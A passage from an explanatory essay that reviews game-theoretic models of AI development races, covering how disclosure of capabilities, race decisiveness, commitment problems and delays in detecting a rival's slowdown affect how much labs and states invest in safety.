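In this two-team case, with enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, disclosure makes the leader safer when the follower has less than half the leader's capability, and less safe when the follower has more than half. These outcomes are equally likely. Disclosure raises average risk only because safety can't exceed 1, so beyond a certain point a longer lead doesn't make the leader any safer.

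The result also depends on the conditions of the race, as the formulas show for a few other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. Under their formulas, however, making capabilities public reduces the risk when enmity and *μ* are both low, as they acknowledge later in the paper. With five teams, doing so makes almost no difference. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and *μ* are low and to keep it secret when either is higher, though they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

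Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, but labs can't easily return to it because they already know a lot about their own models, even if they struggle to measure some capabilities. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the team with the higher score wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), they kept the three states of knowledge and most of the other assumptions, but had two countries compete and gave the one behind some chance of winning.

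Each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*m·k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m·k*ᵢ) + exp(*m·k*ⱼ)].

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, every lab has an equal chance of winning, whatever its performance. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong et al., in which the better performer always wins.

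Suppose two rival states know they are exactly level, enmity is 1, and both have chosen the same safety level, *s*. If one state cuts safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Winning is worth *s* to it, so the expected gain is *smε*/4. The expected loss is *ε*/2, because the state takes on an extra *ε* of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 2/*m*.

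| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a 0.2 lead in performance | Safety level of two level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0 |

Rivals who know they are level abandon safety completely if luck plays no part in who wins, but they take every precaution if luck plays a large enough part, because a little extra speed then adds little to their chance of winning.

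According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure therefore leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to win if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness (*m*). In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public information is less risky than private information when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning.

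The values in that illustration favor the argument. If the better performer always wins, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private. The difference in the illustration therefore comes from luck, and it shrinks again as luck disappears.

Luck reduces the danger more when positions are public, because the danger then comes from close rivals, who are very sensitive to how much a small lead is worth. When positions are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states. A weak state that cannot see its rival's position expects to lose anyway, so it keeps skimping on safety even when the race becomes less decisive, and luck gives it more chances to win with an unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier paper that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information.

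In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that the earlier model didn't match what AI labs were doing. Top labs regularly published results on their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research. That argument has weakened, since labs now hide much of what they once published.

### How decisive the AI race is

If the two models are right about the mechanism, anyone deciding whether labs should reveal their positions needs to know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but they expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

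Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long building one would take. They increased their spending enormously and later went ahead with the first test, although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

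It is harder to tell how decisive a race between AI labs would be. Each new model builds heavily on the last, which suggests high decisiveness. But nobody knows what it would take to build a system that settled the race, or whether one lab could keep such an advantage, which suggests low decisiveness. Decisiveness may also rise as the goal gets closer, in which case disclosure that helped early in the race could become dangerous later.

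Labs can be wrong about how decisive the race is, too. In the model, rivals agree on this, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it doesn't believe so itself. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could needlessly increase risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion about uncertainty over the technology. It models two states that choose between racing and pausing completely. When they are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. Doubling the uncertainty over the technology makes pausing the better choice in a wider range of conditions, because neither state is sure it could win a race.

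In the same model, distant rivals do not always relax. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if a laggard is weak, or if the rivals are only moderately hostile, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. In related work that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Learning that a rival is far behind is therefore reassuring only if that rival has something to lose by taking risks.

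### When the loser can cause a disaster too

The six-month example and *Racing to the Precipice* both assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is doubtful for AI, because a lab in second place may test a dangerous system before it learns that it has lost, or build one afterwards.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, *γ*, ranges from 1, where only the winner's safety level counts, to 0.5, where both count equally. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, whatever the states know about each other.

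The main reason is that each state benefits less from its own precautions. When *γ* is 0.5, half the benefit of a state's precautions depends on its rival winning, and a state with an enmity of 1 places no value on that outcome. If neither state knows its own capability and neither was already choosing full safety, both cut their safety level by half. Carbon emissions pose the same problem, since each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone.

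A smaller effect works in the other direction. If enmity is below 1, weak states take more care, because their choices now matter even when they lose. Moderately capable states, which are more likely to win, are then the riskiest. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should shift attention from stragglers to capable competitors, for instance by encouraging others to share safety knowledge with the leader.

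### Whether a jump in payoffs drives the result

A 2018 blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, objects that models like the one in *Racing to the Precipice* produce a race to the bottom because of a mathematical quirk. If the highest score always wins, a team that is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory with a tiny cut in safety, a jump the post calls a "cliff". The team always makes that cut in safety, however bad a disaster would be, because it wins a large prize while making disaster only slightly more likely.

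Without the cliff, a team has to compare real costs and benefits. The post derives a rule for this: a team should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

Suppose a lab has a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance that its system would be safe. Skimping on safety would raise the first to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent, and lower the second to 76 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent. The ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5. If a rival's victory is worth 70 percent as much to the lab as its own, the relative loss from a rival winning is 0.3, which is below that ratio, so the lab should not skimp. If a rival's victory is worth only 20 percent as much, the loss is 0.8, which is above the ratio, so the lab should skimp.

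The objection also explains why secrecy looks so safe in the earlier model. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell at what point cutting safety would put it ahead, so a small cut only slightly raises its chance of winning. Without secrecy, that chance could jump suddenly, but luck might have made the change gradual anyway. One commenter on the post argued that such jumps mostly don't exist, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that isn't first to market can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that giving teams more information about each other probably isn't a problem.

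That objection goes somewhat too far. The race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model has no cliff, yet disclosure still increases the risk when *m* is above 6, so a steep slope is enough. But the objection does show that the harm from disclosure depends on small leads being worth a great deal, which has to be established for AI labs and can't be taken from the model.

Changing the prize, as well as the contest, can make a race less winner-take-all. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a race in which the highest score still wins, but firms pledge a share of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes winning worth less compared with losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. If firms pledge a share *τ*, the effective enmity is *e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *d* ranges from 0 if they value the donations as much as their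 own profits to 1 if they don't value them at all.

If the teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 pledge 80 percent of the winnings and value the donations half as much as profits, the effective enmity falls from 1 to one-third. The leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the level it chose when the capabilities were secret, so the pledge undoes the harm from disclosure in this case. But it requires every firm to sign and the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a powerful technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

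A smoother prize would not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: the contest for the prize, labs' preference for earlier benefits, and the fact that part of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Another commenter on the blog post thought the real pressure came from short-term finance, since a lab needs profitable results now to pay for its next round of research. In that kind of race, every small improvement earns something, even if no lab ever wins.

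### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers against changing their minds too much because of any one model, including their own. In their model, states choose a safety level once, can't make agreements, and face a fixed tradeoff between safety and performance. Over a longer period, rivals that can see each other's positions might each hold back as long as the other does. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms choose how fast to advance over time.

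Both race models also compare extremes, in which a rival's capability is either completely hidden or completely public. Labs already know something about each other from released models and hiring. A new disclosure would make their estimates more precise, and neither model shows how much that would matter.

Emery-Xu and colleagues urge readers to check the assumptions against real races, and they give four historical cases. Two involve close competitors. The Soviet Union revealed its position by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not respond by racing.

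Neither case is much evidence about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the Space Race was probably less dangerous overall than many other technology races. South Africa had only a few bombs and was far behind the superpowers, so its secrecy can hardly have calmed a race between two close rivals.

The other two cases involve large gaps. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, accepted a treaty and did not race. In the "missile gap" scare, Soviet boasts and mistaken American intelligence led the United States to build long-range missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that reliable information about Soviet missiles might have prevented this buildup. But the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000.

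## The case that labs would race even with full information

The American missile buildup continued after the feared "missile gap" with the Soviet Union turned out not to exist, so ignorance can't have been its only cause. A similar argument holds that AI labs would race even with full information about each other. Secrecy may make them nervous, but on this view they race because getting ahead is lucrative and because none of them can make a promise to slow down that the others would believe.

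Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about governments in 2024. He called hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he thought arms control would be unstable in a tight race. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument and disputes it.

### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly and risky, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer. He gave two main reasons they might not reach it. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a settlement, even one that suits both sides.

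A race between labs wastes value in a similar way if it makes disaster more likely. Suppose the lab that finishes first wins a prize worth 100, but a disaster would leave both labs with nothing. Lab A has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. If the labs race, the risk of disaster is 20 percent, so A expects 64 and B expects 16. If they pace themselves, the risk falls to 5 percent, and they can expect 95 between them. Both would be better off if A got 76 of that and B got 19.

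Private information can block this deal. If B believes it has an even chance of winning, it expects 40 from racing and won't accept less. A still wants at least 64, so they want 104 in total, but only 95 is available. B could show A its models to settle the disagreement over its chances, but B gets better terms if A overestimates those chances, so A has reason to doubt whatever B chooses to show.

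The deal can also fail when both labs agree that A has an 80 percent chance of winning. If A slowed down as agreed, B could break its promise, race, and raise its own chance of winning to, say, 60 percent. Even with a 20 percent risk of disaster, B would then expect 48 instead of 19. A can work this out, so it doesn't slow down. Better information about positions doesn't solve this commitment problem, because neither lab is wrong about anything. The labs need a penalty for breaking the promise, such as a fine from a regulator.

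The problem can get worse over time. A leading lab may sincerely offer to share the benefits of a system it hasn't built yet, but once it has the system, it may need nothing from the others. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's argument to states and regards commitment as the more serious of the two problems. Between states, the fear is that one will attack before its rival can develop superintelligence.

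### A race in which each firm sees the other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) remove uncertainty about positions altogether. In their main model, two firms can always see each other's capability and respond immediately. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Its capability grows at that speed, so it never falls.

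A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. The firms can't change *g*. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

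Until then, firm *i* earns exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ) per unit of time, where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 while its rival stands still earns about 22 percent more. If both advance by 0.1, each earns about 11 percent more. Fudenberg and Koh assume throughout that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms gain when they advance equally.

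Two firms that are level with each other can pace, moving along the safety threshold at speed *g* so that their profits grow without risk, or they can race at speed 1 and move past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare these options using the "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate at which a race from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

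They find that the outcome depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff uses *α* − *β* because when a firm and its rival both slow down, the firm loses some of its own progress but is also harmed less by its rival's. The upper cutoff uses *α* because a firm that slows down alone loses some of its own progress without reducing the harm from its rival's.

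Their formulas also give the payoffs, shown here as multiples of a firm's current profit, using the discount rate of 3 from their illustrations. The last column is for a leader on the threshold whose lead never runs out.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

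### When the hazard is low

If two firms are level on the threshold and one starts racing for good, its rival can never overtake it, because no firm can go faster than speed 1. The risk is then the same as if both raced. The racing firm's profit is at least as high as in a mutual race, because its rival can't be more capable than it would be in one. So a firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff from a mutual race, whatever its rival does. Below the lower cutoff, that payoff is higher than the payoff from mutual pacing, so the firm abandons pacing.

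At an effective hazard of 0.25, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace themselves, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They wouldn't sign an agreement to pace themselves even if a court could enforce it. Threatening to race if the other firm does wouldn't deter it either, because both firms prefer a race.

The rest of society may want something different from the firms, which in the model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. If real labs are in this low-hazard case, neither openness nor an agreement among them will slow them down, so someone outside the industry would have to change the labs' payoffs.

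### When either outcome is possible

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer mutual pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever does better by racing too. The firms' beliefs about each other's strategy therefore determine the outcome, even though each knows the other's capability.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, and a firm on the threshold leads its rival by 0.1. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. It could instead keep to the threshold and let its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and the plan is worth only 0.340. If the rival stops racing and paces alongside the leader, the plan is worth about 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

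The leader risks little by slowing down, because it will see what its rival does once the rival catches up and can respond immediately. It should slow down if it thinks the rival has at least a 17 percent chance of pacing. At an effective hazard of 0.75, the leader would need to be about 69 percent sure that the rival would pace. If the hazard is below about 0.7, the leader would rather race than slow down at once, even if it were certain its rival would cooperate, because its lead is worth too much to give up.

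The longer a firm's lead, the higher the effective hazard must be before the firm would rather give up that lead than keep racing. For a firm that is 0.5 ahead, it must be above about 0.97. The leader's profit in this model depends on how far ahead it is, so a firm with a longer lead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a long lead instead makes the leader more careful, because it only has to finish in front.

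### When the hazard is high

Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't be an equilibrium. Only the leader can reduce the risk this way, because the risk depends on the more capable firm.

Firms may not slow down even when the hazard is high. If they are already far above the threshold, they have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and the systems they have built remain dangerous while they wait. With a constant hazard of 1.25 and the same numbers as before, two evenly matched firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.1 above the threshold. A race takes them past that point before their profits have grown by a quarter, and after that they never pause.

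### Why faster safety progress and patience favour pacing

A firm that paces gives up the difference between full speed and *g*, so it gives up less if safety advances faster. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, two firms that would always race at *g* = 0.5 can sustain pacing at *g* = 0.8, and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

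Faster safety progress also makes racing a little less dangerous, because the leader moves away from the threshold more slowly. This adds some incentive to race, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, it never outweighs the reduction in what firms give up by pacing.

Patience matters because the profits from a race begin immediately, while the hazard grows over time. A more patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later period. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level above the threshold, the later period is no more dangerous than the beginning, and patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

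If the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Real labs do much of the safety research themselves, so *g* depends partly on their choices, but the model leaves this out.

### RAND's model of a choice made once

Firms that can respond to each other immediately don't need binding promises to pace, because each can stop pacing if the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, begins instead with two countries that choose only once. The countries, such as the United States and China, guide what their companies do. They choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both have the same information and agree on the benefits and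 dangers.

In this model, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The one that does gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates.

A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which works like the assurance game.

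For instance, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, each country gets 60 when neither accelerates and 50 when both do, but a country that accelerates alone gets 66. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so each would hold back if it expected the other to.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that one country's acceleration imposes the full harm, *c*, on both. A country whose rival accelerates can't reduce the danger by holding back, so it always accelerates too, however large *c* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to move: the risk of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, so each side acts on its fear of coming second.

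The cost wouldn't cancel out if only the winner's haste could cause the harm. In the example, the countries would then face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* was below about 23 and a coordination game if it was between 23 and 53. Above 53, each would hold back even if its rival accelerated.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose whether to accelerate in each round until AGI arrives. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, they may both hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 10 and the same earnings before AGI at either pace, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 percent. Above that, a one-round head start is worth more than avoiding a permanent race, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems close.

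These threats require each country to notice when the other accelerates, and Abraham and colleagues call for ways to share information and verify commitments. The model assumes there is no private information about payoffs, risks or probabilities, so it can't show that such information is unimportant. It does show that two countries could race even if neither has misjudged the other.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

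*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom if it arrives.

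They also find a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A simpler case with two firms shows the reasoning. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 300. A firm with no rival would expect to lose 60 by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, the firm expects to lose 120 by staying out but only 90 by joining the race with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

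But both firms would stay out if each were sure the other would, so even a race that everyone expects to lose from can be avoidable. Binding promises would help. UChicago Harris reports that in the full model, a firm that convincingly commits to safer, slower development can lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave them all better off.

The pressure to sacrifice safety gives labs a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support industry-wide rules because the rules would relieve that pressure. So a lab that races while calling for rules isn't necessarily being hypocritical.

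In this model, limits on computing power don't always make the race safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above a critical level. Below that level, more resources lower the risk, perhaps because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed.

Economists disagree about how the number of competitors matters. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All the players are equally active, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless one determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage from moving first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay to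 learn from their rivals' experiments.

### How much the contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives illustrative numbers for the part of a race that comes from payoffs. In its main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much compute goes to capability research, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the risk would fall much less.

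The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. The paper sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose the speed in that scenario, and therefore can't show whether the contest is why real labs race. The model does illustrate why safety rules might leave labs' speed unchanged. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, each lab would still gain just as much from going faster under such an agreement.

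If every lab in this model published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Rivals could use the findings, which changes the payoffs because no lab could get ahead. A lab that published only its test scores would reveal its position but keep its lead and its reason to race.

### How the misjudgement view can reply

People who blame misjudgement for races can accept most of this and point to the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that range, two firms with perfect knowledge of each other's capabilities may race only because each expects the other to. The range has width (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows when a rival's progress does more damage. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the upper one stays at 1. Fiercer competition between labs may therefore make their beliefs about each other matter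 more.

Labs may also be wrong about which range they are in. The firms in the model know how dangerous it is to race, but no real lab does. If the effective hazard is 1.2 and both labs think it is 0.4, they will race against their own interests. Seeing every detail of each other's AI models wouldn't help if both underestimated the danger.

The labs might instead disagree about the danger. A lab that puts the effective hazard at 0.4 races whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the hazard at 0.8 also races if it knows the first lab will, because at 0.8 it gains nothing by slowing down alone. Both race because the less worried lab does, so evidence that changed that lab's mind could stop the race.

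Governments could make a similar mistake. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing underestimate the dangers and may overestimate the prize, since it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. In the RAND example with *c* at 10, halving the gap between first and second place, from 80 to 40, also halves the gain from accelerating alone, from 16 to 8. The countries would then be in a coordination game but might still believe they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

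This reply shows that better information could stop some races, but much of that information would have to be about the danger. A lab can learn exactly how close its rival is without learning anything more about the danger. Shared evidence about the danger may not be enough either, because, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, countries can look at the same information and judge the risks differently.

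### What would show that labs face a prisoner's dilemma

Labs might race in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but in both they would accept an enforceable rule that slowed all of them down. A lab that refused such a rule might be in the low-hazard case, where it prefers to race.

A lab's response to a rival's slowdown is more telling, but even a lab in a prisoner's dilemma might slow down too if it feared retaliation later. A court order that stopped one lab for a year would be a better test than a voluntary pause, because its rivals would have no reason to doubt the halt and little to fear from the halted lab during that year. If they kept going at full speed, with less safety work than they would choose without competition, that would be strong evidence of a dilemma.

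Estimating the payoffs is another way to test whether labs face a dilemma. The RAND condition depends on how much speeding up improves a player's chance of coming first, how much more first place is worth than second, and how large the shared harm is. Past model releases give some idea of how much labs earn when they come second, and a small gap between first and second place would count against a dilemma. The shared harm is much harder to estimate, because the catastrophe has never happened. Predicting a lab's behaviour requires knowing the lab's own estimate of that harm, which it may not want to reveal to its rivals.

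## The case that what matters is seeing whether a rival has slowed

In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each of two labs would slow down if it expected the other to. Such a lab needs to find out quickly whether its rival has slowed down, and needs some confidence that its own slowdown would lead the rival to slow down too. It may not need to know exactly how good the rival's models are. On this view, labs race more because they distrust each other and can't see what their rivals are doing than because they don't know how advanced their rivals are.

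Fudenberg and Koh develop this idea in *Racing to Ruin*, their July 2026 paper about two firms deciding when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. They first assume that each firm sees the other's decisions instantly, then that it sees them after a delay, and finally that it is unsure whether the other would ever stop.

### When each firm can see the other stop

The two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. As in the pacing model, profits depend on each firm's progress, and a disaster ends them for good. As long as either firm is advancing, both face a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the technology improves. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

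A firm that continues a little longer earns more but risks losing everything. If it is level with its rival and the rival stands still, continuing is worthwhile as long as the firm's profit grows faster than the hazard rate. The threshold is the first point at which profit no longer grows that fast.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for market share. With one set of values, continuing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time, of which 0.3 comes from its product being worth more and 0.5 from taking customers from its rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2, grows by about 50% every time unit, and reaches the threshold of 0.8 after about 3.5 units.

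Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past the threshold in any equilibrium. They use backward induction, working out the last decision first. Suppose both firms are still advancing at the threshold and one of them stops. The other sees this at once and stops too, because going on alone isn't worth the risk.

The first firm can predict all of this. If it stops at the threshold, the race ends immediately, with the firms level and the danger over. If it keeps going, at best its rival stands still, and even then the extra profit wouldn't justify the risk, so it stops. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it.

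The firms may also stop at different times before the threshold. They can't plan to stop together before it, because either would gain by continuing for a while after the other had stopped.

If firms can observe each other instantly, the race is certain to end, but it may end late. In the market example, the chance of a disaster before the threshold is 78 percent. A firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop after about 1.9 units, by which point the chance of a disaster is 44 percent.

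### When the news arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at a rate *ω*, so the average delay, or detection lag, is 1/*ω*. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

When the firm learns that its rival has stopped, it doesn't learn when, so it doesn't know exactly how advanced the rival is. Past the threshold this makes no difference, because the firm wants to stop no matter where the rival stopped. This part of the model supports the view that knowing whether a rival has stopped matters more than knowing how advanced it is.

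The paper's main example starts with both firms already past the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α* of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β* of 0.25. The hazard rate *λ* is 1, and the discount rate *r*, which measures impatience, is 0.1. If the firms could observe each other instantly, both would stop immediately. The payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current profit.

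| Outcome | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 1.18 |
| One stops and its rival never finds out | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10. Until the news arrives, its profit shrinks as its rival advances, and the danger continues. Then the rival stops and the firm is safe. Stopping first is worth 0.74 + 9.26 × *ω*/(*ω* + 1.35), which is more than the 1.18 from racing only if *ω* is above 1/15. The general formula for this cutoff is

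*ω̄* = *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) = (0.1 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15.

If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 time units to arrive on average, racing forever can be an equilibrium. Each firm expects the other to keep racing until the news arrives, so neither gains by stopping first. If both race forever, a disaster is certain eventually. Other equilibria exist in which both firms stop. If the average lag is shorter than 15 units, both firms stop in every equilibrium unless a disaster comes first.

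Fifteen units is a long time in this example, because with a hazard rate of 1, a disaster arrives after one time unit on average. If a firm stops first when the lag is 15 units, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the news reaches its rival before a disaster happens. The firm is still willing to stop first because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

The cutoff is much stricter for impatient firms and for less dangerous technologies. If the hazard rate is 0.6 and the discount rate is 1, the longest lag that rules out endless racing falls from 15 units to 0.7. A higher *α* also makes the cutoff stricter, because a firm gives up more by stopping. A higher *β* relaxes it, because a firm that stops suffers from its rival's progress only until the rival learns that it has stopped, whereas two racing firms hurt each other for as long as the race lasts.

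### Why fast detection keeps the overshoot small

Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would prefer to stop second, because the second firm to stop advances a little further and keeps that advantage. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to stop, and while they wait, the technology moves further past the threshold.

Fast detection limits this overshoot by shrinking the reward for waiting. Suppose *ω* is 10, so the average detection lag is a tenth of a time unit. Stopping first is worth 8.90, while a firm that keeps racing until it learns its rival has stopped gets 9.53, or 0.63 more. But while both firms hold out, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 per time unit, mostly because of the danger. In less than a tenth of a unit, each has lost more than the 0.63 it could gain by stopping second.

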